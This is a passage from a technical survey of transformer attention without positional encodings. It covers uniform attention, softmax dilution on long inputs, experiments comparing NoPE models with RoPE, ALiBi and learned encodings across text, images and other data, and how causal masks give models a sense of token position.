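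RoPE and NoPE models both begin with nearly flat attention, so the gap that Gelberg and colleagues found between them must come from how easily training can change that attention. RoPE includes distance in the formula for the attention score, so a small change in the queries and keys can move weight towards a chosen distance. A NoPE model first needs hidden states that differ by position before it can do the same.

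Chowdhury's analysis also shows that uniform attention in every layer doesn't give all tokens equal influence. Suppose two causal layers each replace a token's state with the plain average of the visible states. The fourth token then gets 52 per cent of its final state from the first token, 27 per cent from the second, 15 per cent from the third and 6 per cent from itself. The first token has the largest share because it is part of all four first-layer averages that the second layer combines. If each layer instead keeps half of the old state and adds half of the average, the shares are 26, 19, 16 and 39 per cent. The first and last tokens then have more influence than the middle ones, even though attention is still uniform.

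Averaging also makes the hidden states more alike with each layer. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, found that this happens quickly in untrained transformers unless the layers' outputs are scaled down according to the network's depth. Assuming uniform attention, they also proved that the query and key gradients vanish once all the states are equal. The condition in Gelberg and colleagues' theorem is therefore more realistic in deep layers than in the first, which fits the wider gradient gap they measured in the deep layers.

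Giorlandino and Goldt found that gradients can vanish even when the states differ. Below their threshold, the query and key gradients shrink towards zero as the sequence gets longer. This result holds only before the first training update, which also changes the embeddings through the connections that carry hidden states past the attention step. After that, the embeddings are no longer unrelated random vectors, as the proof requires.

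Starting with roughly uniform attention helps training. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a one-layer transformer to fill in missing words in simple stories. With small initial query and key weights, attention started out spread over the text and became more varied as the model learned. When the initial weights were large, attention collapsed onto a few tokens and the model failed to train effectively.

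However, training doesn't always move attention away from its uniform starting weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes a text classifier in which one learned query attended to the hidden states of a recurrent network. The paper reports that dot-product attention always converged to uniform weights until a different initialisation of the query fixed the problem. Missing position information can't have been the cause, because a recurrent network reads words in order and its hidden states already carried that information.

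Results from language models suggest that a small amount of explicit position information helps early in training. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that NoPE slowed training and could cause sudden jumps in the loss, while applying RoPE to as little as 10 per cent of the dimensions could match full RoPE. These results measure loss, so they don't establish that flat attention caused the slowdown. Normalising the queries and keys also reduced the instability, without adding position information.

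### When the order a task needs is hidden

A fully trained model can still have uniform attention, because equal weights may be the best weights available to it. The following derivation is not from the published work above, but it uses only basic probability.

Suppose a model must output the value of the previous item. It has $m$ earlier items to draw on but can't detect their order. The items are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each is equally likely to be the previous one. The model outputs a weighted average with weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that sum to 1. If item $k$ is the right one, the expected squared error is

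$$(1-w_k)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_j^2=1-2w_k+\sum_j w_j^2$$

Averaging over the $m$ possibilities for $k$ gives

$$1-\frac{2}{m}+\sum_j w_j^2$$

The sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, and the error is then $1-1/m$. For four items the results are:

| Attention weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All on the previous item, with position known | 0 |
| 1/4 on each item | 0.75 |
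| 0.7 on one item and 0.1 on each of the others, order unknown | 1.02 |
| All on one item, order unknown | 1.5 |

A model that ignores the items and always outputs 0 has an error of 1. A sharp guess is therefore worse than ignoring the items, and uniform attention is only slightly better than ignoring them, with an error of 0.99 for 100 items.

The same holds for predicting words. If the answer is one of four different words and nothing distinguishes them, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/4. A head with uniform attention can produce exactly those probabilities. The loss is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, just as it was $\ln 2$ for the model that had to choose between "dog" and "man".

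Content can make some candidates more likely than others. If, based on content, one item is the right answer with probability 0.7 and the other three with probability 0.1 each, the same calculation gives best weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the error falls to 0.48. Uniform attention is best only if all the candidates are equally likely given their content. This is rare in ordinary text, where, for example, a verb is unlikely to be the word after "the".

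Uniform weights are optimal only if the head also has no access to token order. This holds in a bidirectional NoPE model, and in a single causal layer for the tokens before the current one. A causal model with more layers can recover some of the order and do better than the uniform average. If the order stays hidden, longer training won't sharpen the weights, because they are already optimal. But flatness caused by small initial weights usually fades during training.

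### Averaging maps over many inputs

Averaging can make a sharp head look uniform, as in the earlier example of the four texts. Without position encodings, random token order is enough to cause this. For example, in lists of the colours red, green, blue and yellow, every token might put 0.97 of its weight on "red" and 0.01 on each other colour. If the colours are in random order, "red" appears equally often in each of the four places, so every cell of the averaged map is 0.25.

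The general rule also follows directly from the symmetry of attention, with no need for a published theorem. Call tokens exchangeable if every order of the same tokens is equally likely. In the first layer, the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ depends on the content of those two tokens and on which other tokens are visible, but not on their places. Swapping tokens $j$ and $l$, neither of which is $i$, moves the weight from one cell to the other. Both orders are equally likely, so the two cells have the same average:

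$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{ij}]=\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{il}]\qquad\text{for } j,l\neq i$$

The diagonal cell can differ from the others because its query and key come from the same token. If each colour puts 0.97 of its weight on itself, the averaged map has 0.97 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere. If red and green instead put 0.97 of their weight on each other, and blue and yellow do the same, the diagonal is 0.01 and the other three cells in each row are 0.33. This second map doesn't show that each colour attends almost entirely to one partner in every list.

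With a causal mask, the rule still holds for the earlier tokens in a first-layer row, since swapping two of them doesn't change what the current token can attend to. It may not hold in later layers, where the second token's state combines information from two tokens and the tenth's from ten. In a bidirectional NoPE model, the rule holds in every layer because every layer is equivariant.

Words in real text aren't exchangeable. "Barack" tends to come just before "Obama", and "the" comes before its noun. A first-layer head that matches such pairs by content can produce a stripe next to the diagonal in an averaged map, even without position information. Shuffling the words before running the model removes this effect, so any remaining difference among the off-diagonal cells of a first-layer row, beyond sampling noise, must come from position. The heatmaps of SASRec, a model that recommends the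 next item to a shopper, are also averages over many inputs, so a stripe in them could come from content alone.

### Long inputs

Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose one key scores 5 more than all the others, which score the same. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n-1}$$

If one key's score is 5 higher than the others, which are all equal, softmax gives it a weight of 0.54 among 128 tokens and 0.07 among 2,048. To keep a weight of 0.54 in the longer text, the key's lead would have to grow from 5 to 7.8.

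A lead of 5 is realistic. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. A gap of 5.7 limits the weight on any one of 4,000 tokens to about 7 per cent. But the largest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow over 99 per cent of the weight to fall on one token.

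Veličković and colleagues prove that this dilution eventually affects every softmax head that attends to the whole text, in both causal and bidirectional models. A fixed vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, each attention step averages vectors, and the feed-forward networks are continuous, so the hidden states stay within a bounded region however long the text is. The scores are then bounded too, and each weight has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

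Under the theorem, the weights can stay unequal. If half of the tokens score 1 more than the other half, they hold 73 per cent of the total weight at any length. In the example with a lead of 5, the best key still has 148 times the weight of any other key in the longer text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes the same process in terms of entropy, which must grow like $\ln n$ when the scores are bounded. The ratio of entropy to its maximum approaches 1, but the entropy can remain a fixed amount below that maximum.

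RoPE doesn't prevent dilution, because rotating a query or key doesn't change its length, so the scores stay bounded. ALiBi can prevent it, because its penalty keeps growing with distance. With equal content scores and a slope of 1/2, the current token gets at least 39 per cent of the weight however long the text is, because the exponentials of the penalties add up to no more than 2.54.

Measurements on trained models show dilution in some heads but not in others. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure effective length, one version of which is $1/\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2$. This version equals $n$ for a uniform row and 1 for a row with all its weight on one token. For the key with a lead of 5, it rises from 3.4 at 128 tokens to 200 at 2,048. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RoPE, they found a first-layer head whose effective length grew roughly in proportion to the text and reached a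 few hundred tokens. A head near the end of the network stayed at 1 to 2 tokens at every length they tested. This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires dilution at some length. For a head with large score gaps, that length may be far beyond any real text.

*LaPA²* (2025), a method for steering long generated texts with a fixed prefix, measured how the share of attention on the prefix fell as the model wrote more. The share closely followed $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens written so far and $C$ and $D$ are constants. This decline is expected if the average exponentiated score of the prefix stays in a fixed ratio to that of the other tokens.

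*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that diluted attention may leave a layer's result intact. For example, if the irrelevant tokens have values of zero, a weight of 0.07 shortens the relevant token's vector but keeps its direction, and normalisation can restore its length. Dilution becomes a problem when many competing tokens have nonzero values.

The most direct remedy is to increase the scores as the text grows. SSMax does this by multiplying them by a constant times $\ln n$. From 128 to 2,048 tokens, this raises a lead from 5 to 7.9 and keeps the weight at 0.56. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) applies SSMax to retrieval from very large collections of documents. It also adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so a head that finds no good match produces a small output instead of an average of irrelevant tokens.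 Models without position encodings also need their scores scaled up. When Gelberg and colleagues removed the encodings from a trained model, the best multiplier for texts twice the training length was 1.29.

Wang and colleagues learn a separate adjustment for each head instead of using one multiplier for all heads. They argue that a head that looks up a single fact needs a constant effective length, while a head that summarises the whole text needs one that grows with the text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* instead replaces the softmax with entmax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero. In one standard version of entmax, if one key scores at least 2 higher than all the others, and the others have equal scores, it gets all the weight regardless of how many other keys there are.

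In causal models without position encodings, the position signal from the mask also weakens as the sequence gets longer. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) consider a layer that averages all visible tokens uniformly. Around position 1,000, the averages for two tokens ten places apart share 99 per cent of their terms, so if the values are unrelated, the two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Around position 20, the similarity at the same distance is only about 0.72. Measurements on untrained models followed this pattern, and outputs late in an 8,000-token sequence were almost indistinguishable over most distances. Later layers then receive nearly identical states for neighbouring tokens, so they give those tokens nearly equal scores and their attention flattens too.

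## Training experiments with position encodings removed

Researchers measure how much position encodings help by training the same model twice on the same real data, once with them and once without. Without them, bidirectional text models fail almost completely, causal text models usually get a few per cent worse, and image classifiers lose about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

### Bidirectional text models

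In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT-type model to fill in missing words in 128-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model that spread its guess evenly over four words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 4. With position encodings, the model's perplexity was 4.06 (learned vectors), 4.07 (sinusoidal) and 4.00 (ALiBi). Without them, it was far worse, at 147.18.

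Haviv and colleagues describe this as a failure to converge, but most of the gap would remain however well training went. BERT's recipe selects 15 per cent of the tokens for prediction and replaces four fifths of those with the same blank symbol, which makes about 15 blanks in 128 tokens. A bidirectional NoPE model has to make the same prediction for every blank. If the 15 missing words all differed and the model had the full list, the best it could do would be to give each word a probability of 1/15, for a perplexity of 15 on the blanks. Repeats of words like "the" would lower that figure, but a real model also has to guess the list from the words that remain, which would raise it.

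Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, had found a similar failure a year earlier. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, without position encodings on books and Wikipedia, and then trained it further on standard language tests. They compared it with a normal RoBERTa, with one that had position encodings but learned from sentences with shuffled words, and with one that started the tests from random weights. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

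| Test | Normal | Shuffled sentences | No encodings | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 81.5 |
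| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |

On most of these tests, a model pretrained on billions of words without position encodings did little better than one that started from random weights. The last two rows also show that some tests depend little on word order, since a model can score above 80 per cent on them without any pretraining.

The model trained on shuffled sentences did far better than the one without position encodings, although neither had access to normal word order. Its position vectors still indicated which words were close together and so probably came from the same sentence, whereas the NoPE model had to treat the whole passage as one bag of words. Sinha and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling words across entire 512-token passages. Accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent on QNLI and 77.3 per cent on PAWS, but stayed above the NoPE model's.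 The remaining advantage probably comes from fine-tuning on the test tasks, which used normal sentences, because a model with position vectors can learn something about word order at that stage and a bidirectional NoPE model can't.

Training problems played some part in this experiment. The NoPE model had the highest perplexity of all the versions, higher even than a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency. A NoPE model could match that model by ignoring context and predicting common words, so its perplexity was higher than its design required.

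### The 2022 experiments on causal models

Haviv and colleagues ran the same comparison on causal models of four sizes, with 1,024-token inputs from the Pile. The results, in perplexity, were very different:

| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350M | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760M | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
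| 1.3B | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

At every size, the NoPE model came within 0.11 of the one with learned encodings. ALiBi was clearly better than both, but its lead over NoPE shrank from 2.21 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. Irie and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that language models for speech recognition did better without sinusoidal encodings than with them, and Stella Biderman had got similar results with and without encodings in a small character-level model.

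Position encodings helped more on longer inputs. In the 1.3B model, ALiBi's lead over NoPE grew from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. The gap between NoPE and learned encodings was 0.05 at 1,024 tokens and 0.15 at 2,048, so Haviv and colleagues' description of it as almost constant is true only up to 1,024 tokens.

Haviv and colleagues also trained a 247M-parameter model on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and got a perplexity of 20.97 without encodings and 20.42 with learned ones. One pair of runs can't show whether a difference that small is due to chance, because training starts from random weights. Five earlier runs of a similar model, identical except for the random seed, had differed by up to 0.9. But the NoPE model came last of the four in all eight settings they tried. If the encodings made no difference, the chance of that would be $(1/4)^8$, or about 1 in 65,000, so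 the NoPE model's small disadvantage is very unlikely to be luck.

### The probe and the shuffled text

Haviv and colleagues tested whether the 1.3B NoPE model had recovered token positions by training probes on its hidden states. A probe is a small network that predicts something from a frozen model's hidden states, in this case which of the 1,024 positions a token occupies. They trained a separate probe for each layer and measured how far off its predictions were on average.

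At the start of the network, the probe on the NoPE model predicted position no better than chance. Within four layers it was more accurate than the same kind of probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it did about as well as the one on the model with learned encodings. In the last few layers, the probes got worse for every model. The NoPE probe's predictions became less precise further into the text, as one would expect if the position information comes from the causal mask, whose signal weakens as the text gets longer.

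A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain position information, but the model may not use it. Haviv and colleagues therefore took the NoPE model trained on WikiText-103, picked one token to predict in each of 100 passages, and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss on the chosen tokens rose from about 4 to about 11.

The model's predictions clearly depend on word order. It is less clear that they depend on the positions the probe found, because shuffling the whole prefix usually also changes the last word before the one to predict. A model that used only that last word, with no position information, would also get much worse. The loss after shuffling is very high, equivalent to giving the right word a probability of about 1 in 60,000. An even guess over the model's 267,000-word vocabulary would give it 1 in 267,000, a loss of 12.5. Some of the increase may come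 from the model never having seen scrambled text in training.

### Scores on language tasks

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, compared designs for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. They trained four causal models with 1.3 billion parameters each and averaged each model's accuracy over 27 tasks, on which random guessing gets 33.3 per cent. The model without position encodings scored 41.23 per cent, compared with 41.46 for RoPE, 41.71 for learned encodings and 43.70 for ALiBi.

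When Le Scao and colleagues switched from one web corpus to the Pile, the average rose by 1.1 points, more than it did from adding learned encodings or RoPE. ALiBi beat no encoding by 2.5 points, so their description of the NoPE model as "competitive" fits only if ALiBi is left out. They trained these models on 112 billion tokens, while Haviv and colleagues trained their Pile models on about 2.6 billion, or two tokens per parameter. The small gap that Haviv and colleagues found therefore wasn't just a result of short training.

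### Causal models in 2025 and 2026

RoPE has since replaced learned encodings as the usual baseline, and models without encodings appear to trail it by more than they trailed learned encodings. Wang and colleagues trained models of four designs on web text for their AdaRoPE paper, and the NoPE versions ended with a loss 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the RoPE versions. Gelberg and colleagues found that RoPE stayed ahead throughout a training run of 16 billion tokens. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026), which compares several encodings over multiple random seeds, reports a perplexity of 33.66 without encodings and about 29.7 with RoPE.

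The largest gaps come from Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*. They trained on 4,096-token inputs, four times as long as those in the main experiments of 2022. Since the corpora differ, it makes more sense to compare the percentage by which perplexity rises without encodings than the perplexities themselves:

| Causal model | Compared with | Rise in perplexity |
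|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues, 1.3B | Learned | 0.4% |
| Haviv and colleagues, 1.3B | ALiBi | 4.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA design, 430M | RoPE | 4.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 design, 430M | RoPE | 5.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA design, 1.3B | RoPE | 4.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMoE design, 2.7B | RoPE | 7.6% |
| *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* | RoPE | 13% |
| Lévy and colleagues, 350M | RoPE | 33% |
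| Lévy and colleagues, 1B | RoPE | 11% |

The well-known result that causal models hardly need position encodings therefore depends partly on which encodings they are compared with. Learned encodings were a weak baseline. The 2022 model already trailed ALiBi by about as much as the models of Wang and colleagues trail RoPE.

Input length may explain some of the rest. When Lévy and colleagues tested their 1B models on books, the NoPE model had a perplexity of 21.0 between positions 2,000 and 4,000, compared with 17.2 to 17.5 for the models trained with position encodings. The NoPE model's perplexity was at least 20 per cent higher, about twice the gap on text like its training data. Books also differ from web pages in other ways, so length isn't the only possible reason.

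Their smallest model, with 124M parameters, is an outlier. Its perplexity was 250.63 without encodings and 18.95 with RoPE. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because the 125M model from 2022 trained without trouble on shorter inputs. It seems more likely that the training run went wrong, as NoPE runs are prone to sudden jumps in the loss.

The comparisons behind these failures may be unfair to NoPE models, because researchers usually choose the learning rate and other settings for a model with position encodings and then apply them unchanged to the NoPE version. For WikiText-103, Haviv and colleagues used the settings that an earlier paper had published for a sinusoidal model. In their experiments on data other than text, Lévy and colleagues tuned the settings on a RoPE model. A NoPE model with its own settings might do better, so the measured gaps probably overstate how much removing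 position encodings hurts performance.

The drop in accuracy also varies from task to task. In all four designs that Wang and colleagues tested, removing RoPE lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description, by 2.6 to 4.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the NoPE model did better than the RoPE model in three of the four designs. The NoPE models' average score over seven tests was 0.9 to 3.2 points lower than that of the RoPE models.

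### Copying and retrieval

On some artificial tasks, causal models do better without position encodings. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer models to copy ten random tokens after a delay. A marker and random filler follow the ten tokens, and then a second marker signals the model to start copying. They trained the models with the two markers 15 to 25 tokens apart, then tested other distances. They kept the input at 256 tokens so that no position fell outside the training range.

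The models copied well at the trained distances with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding (NoPE). At new distances, NoPE did best and RoPE did worst. The ranking was the same in a harder version that required copying only the even numbers. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found a similar advantage for NoPE in 2023 on inputs longer than those in training.

Nevermann and Gros don't identify the mechanism. One possibility is that a RoPE head learns to attend a fixed number of tokens back, which works for the trained delays but fails for others. A NoPE head can't do this directly, so training may push it towards finding the first marker by its content, which works at any distance. Testing this would require examining the attention heads.

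The result has two limitations. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, reasoning that a run that never learns to copy can't show how well a model copies at new distances. The five runs differed little, but the reported results are still best-case. Also, in narrower models with the same number of layers, the NoPE version struggled to copy even at the trained distances, while RoPE and ALiBi were much more stable.

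In the language-model retrieval tests in *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding*, the NoPE models were the most reliable at finding a fact planted in a 512-token text. Their accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent, with almost no difference between early and late facts, but at 2,048 tokens their results varied widely with the random seed. Across the 30 models compared, those with worse perplexity tended to retrieve more reliably, so perplexity alone is a poor guide to retrieval ability.

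Lévy and colleagues made the task harder by adding a decoy. Their text links a topic to a codeword, digresses for up to 2,048 tokens, links the same topic to a wrong codeword, and then prompts for the original one. On the hardest version, the 1B NoPE model ranked the right codeword above the decoy in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for standard RoPE and 78 per cent for a RoPE version with slower rotations. A causal model can evidently still be biased towards recent text without position encodings.

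Neither the slower-rotating RoPE model nor the NoPE model could handle texts much longer than the 4,096 tokens used in training. On positions 8,000 to 16,000, the RoPE model's perplexity rose above 450, and the NoPE model's rose even higher. Success at copying over a new distance within a familiar length doesn't carry over to reading a text of unfamiliar length.

### Images

The original vision transformer still works without position encodings, although it is bidirectional like the BERT-type models that fail without them. It divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square, and uses the patches as tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compares it with a "bag of patches" version that has no position encodings. With five labelled examples per class, a simple classifier using the trained model's output correctly identified 61.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs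 without encodings and 64.2 per cent with them. Accuracy was almost the same whether the encodings numbered the patches in one sequence, gave their row and column, or gave the distance between them.

Later image classifiers lost even less accuracy without position encodings. *Transformer in Transformer* (2021) describes a model that also splits each patch into smaller pieces and has separate encodings for patches and pieces. Its accuracy was 81.5 per cent with both encodings and 80.5 with neither. Candogan and colleagues report a drop from 81.9 to 81.5 per cent when they removed the position encodings from a model with 86 million parameters, but the model still received position information from distance-based factors on its attention scores.

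The loss is probably small mainly because each patch contains so much information. A single word piece reveals little about a sentence, whereas a patch of 256 pixels can show an eye, a wheel or a stretch of feathers. The pixels inside each patch also keep their arrangement, so removing the position encodings removes only the information about where the patches belong. A classifier that detects an eye, a beak and some feathers can label the image "bird" without using their arrangement. It also makes only one prediction for the whole image, so it avoids the problem of identical predictions for every blank.

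Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, tested how much the arrangement of pixels inside patches matters. They scrambled the pixels of each image but attached each pixel's true coordinates to it. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches fell from 76.7 to 61.7 per cent accuracy, a far larger drop than any from removing patch positions. Their own model, the Perceiver, stayed at 78.0 per cent because it attends to single pixels instead of patches and could still use the coordinates. Cutting an image into patches therefore gives the model more information about which pixels belong together than the position encodings do. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that swap nearby pixels before forming the patches.

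The benefit of position encodings also depends on the images. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that they improve accuracy only on datasets where the location of something in an image helps predict the image's class.

A vision transformer trained with position encodings can rely heavily on them even if retraining without them lowers accuracy only slightly. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes edits to the features that carry position inside trained classifiers. Exchanging those features between patches of the same image lowered accuracy by 25 to 32 points, while replacing them with the features of the same patch in another image lowered it by at most 0.7. Wrong positions mislead a classifier that has learned to rely on position encodings, but a classifier trained without them can learn to use other cues. The loss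 from retraining therefore measures how well other information can replace position, and it may greatly understate how much a given model uses position.

### Music, DNA and time series

Lévy and colleagues also removed position encodings from models of music, DNA and brain activity, with three random seeds for each. They compared them with DaRoPE, their variant of RoPE, which keeps the fast rotations and makes the slow ones depend on the content of the tokens:

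| Data | Loss with DaRoPE | Loss without encodings | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales | 0.455 | 1.163 | 103% |
| Piano performances | 1.418 | 1.508 | 9% |
| Human genome | 4.315 | 4.349 | 3% |
| Brain activity during sleep | 4.224 | 4.432 | 23% |

Removing position information hurt performance on the brain recordings, which are time series, or sequences of measurements taken at regular intervals. These recordings contain rhythms, which are patterns in the order of the measurements.

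Other series may need order less. If the readings vary independently around a fixed level, the best forecast is their average, which uniform attention can compute without position information. Order matters when the series has a trend. The series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 contain the same readings, but if the trend continues, the next value is 5 in the first and 0 in the second. A bidirectional forecaster that pools its outputs without position information has to predict the same number for both. If the two series are equally common, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average next value, 2.5, which is off by 2.5 every time.

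Shuffling the readings before they enter a trained forecaster is a quick way to test whether it uses their order. A large rise in error shows that it does. If the error hardly changes, either the order contains nothing useful or the forecaster failed to learn from it. A second forecaster of a different design can help distinguish these cases. If it is more accurate on the original series and gets much worse on the same shuffled data, the order was useful and the first forecaster missed it.

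## Where models without position encodings get their sense of order

Causal language models usually perform only a few per cent worse without position encodings, and Haviv and colleagues used a probe to find token positions in the hidden states of one such model. Its embeddings and attention score formula don't contain positions, so the information must come from the causal mask, which lets each token attend to one more token than the previous token can. A head with uniform attention turns this growing number into differences between hidden states, which later layers can use. Uniform attention can therefore provide position information, even though it can also result from a lack of it.

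### Counting with a start token

Many models begin every text with the same special token. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single causal layer can then recover every token's position. They chose the weights by hand:

1. Every embedding has a 1 as its first entry. The second entry is 1 for the start token and 0 for all other tokens, and the third is 0 for every token.
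2. The keys depend only on the first entry, so they are all equal. Whatever its query, the token at position $t$ gives each of its $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$.
3. The values depend only on the second entry, so the start token has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0. The head's output is therefore $1/t$, which goes into the third entry of the hidden state.
4. The feed-forward network converts $1/t$ into $t$.

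With a start token in front of "dog bites man", the head outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The outputs are the same for "man bites dog" because only the start token has a nonzero value.

The start token also avoids the problem in Furuya and colleagues' proof, where every position in a text of one repeated token has the same hidden state. Because the first token differs from the rest, the average changes at each position.

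Later layers can turn these positions into distances. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the query at position $t$ the entries 1 and $-t$, and the key at position $i$ the entries $i$ and 1. Multiplying them adds a distance term to the usual comparison of content:

$$q_t\cdot k_i=\text{content}+(1)(i)+(-t)(1)=\text{content}-(t-i)$$

Before scaling, this is the ALiBi penalty with a slope of 1, in a model that has no position encoding.

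The construction needs more precision as the text gets longer. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, the head's outputs differ by only one millionth. From about position 200, some neighbouring positions round to the same output in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The feed-forward network must also be wide enough to convert every possible output correctly, so a network of fixed size can count only up to some maximum length.

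The proof doesn't imply that training produces these weights. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention weights of a trained NoPE model with those of trained models that had position encodings, using the same inputs from SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In each layer, they looked for the two most similar heads, one from each model. The NoPE model was most similar to the one with T5's learned distance term and least similar to those with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE. They take this as a sign that NoPE models learn something like relative position.

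The evidence for that is weak. Two layers count as similar if one pair of heads matches, however different the other heads are. Training can also leave T5's distance term close to zero in some heads, which then compare tokens by content alone, just as NoPE heads do. The match may therefore come from heads that ignore position in both models.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the models could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. They trained the models on ten small tasks, such as copying and addition, mostly with problems of up to 20 items, and tested them on problems of up to 40. The NoPE model matched or beat the one with T5's distance term, while the models with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE did poorly.

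*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the sinusoidal models had trained only on early positions, so they had never seen the later position vectors. In its own experiments, where training covered all the position vectors, models with absolute encodings did better than NoPE models. It also argues that $1/t$ is a weaker signal than an explicit encoding. For example, a position vector can mark every second token directly, but a network that starts from $1/t$ has to distinguish 1/100 from 1/101 to do the same.

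### Shrinking variance

Even without a start token, the variance of a head's output under uniform attention depends on position. At position $i$, the head averages $i$ values. If these are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $v$, their average has variance $v/i$. The variance at position 4 is therefore a quarter of the variance at position 1, and at position 100 it is a hundredth. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) derived this result for an untrained causal model without position encodings in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*.

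A single output is enough to estimate the variance, because the estimate comes from the spread of its many entries (768 in their model). With random matrices like theirs, the estimate is typically off by a little under 10 per cent, which places token 10 to within about one position but token 500 only to within about 45. This fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe's predictions became less precise further into the text.

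This signal survives layer normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to the same size, because each layer adds the attention output to the token's own embedding, and rescaling the sum doesn't change the proportions of the two. With Chi and colleagues' settings, attention contributes over 99 per cent of the variance of the sum at position 1 and about 32 per cent at position 512, a difference that later layers can use.

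Chi and colleagues tested whether a model that had never been trained carries position information. They froze its random weights and replaced the word embeddings with random vectors, so that a probe couldn't rely on anything about language. As a baseline, always guessing the middle of the 512-token input would be wrong by 128 positions on average. The probe could predict position, and it did better as they added layers. The causal mask and the untrained layers therefore produce position information by themselves.

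The variance shrinks in this way only if attention is spread out. With unequal weights, the variance of the output is

$$v\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2$$

This is $v$ divided by the effective length that Wang and colleagues measured. If a head always puts all its weight on one token, its output has the same variance at every position. Chi and colleagues' published variance for the attention scores is too small by a factor of 12, the number of heads. The corrected standard deviation is about 0.31, which still leaves the weights fairly even, so the argument holds.

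Repeated words weaken the signal, because copies of the same value don't cancel out. If two randomly chosen tokens match with probability $p$, the variance at position $i$ becomes

$$v\left[\frac1i+\left(1-\frac1i\right)p\right]$$

With $p=0.01$, the variance falls by less than half between positions 100 and 1,000, from about $0.020v$ to about $0.011v$, and it never drops below $0.01v$. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes every token is different, which isn't true of real text.

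In the lowest layer of a trained NoPE model, attention was still spread almost evenly, and the variance fell with position much as predicted. The higher layers departed from the prediction, perhaps because they depend more on the meaning of the text. In a bidirectional model, attention at every position averages all $n$ tokens, so the variance is $v/n$ everywhere and carries no information about position.

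### Similar neighbours

Uniform attention also makes nearby hidden states resemble each other. Take the average of the first $k$ values and the average of the first $m$, where $k$ is smaller than $m$ and the values are unrelated vectors of length 1. The two averages share $k$ values, each of which adds $1/(km)$ to their dot product, for a total of $1/m$. Their lengths are $1/\sqrt k$ and $1/\sqrt m$, so their cosine similarity is

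$$\frac{1/m}{(1/\sqrt k)(1/\sqrt m)}=\sqrt{\frac km}$$

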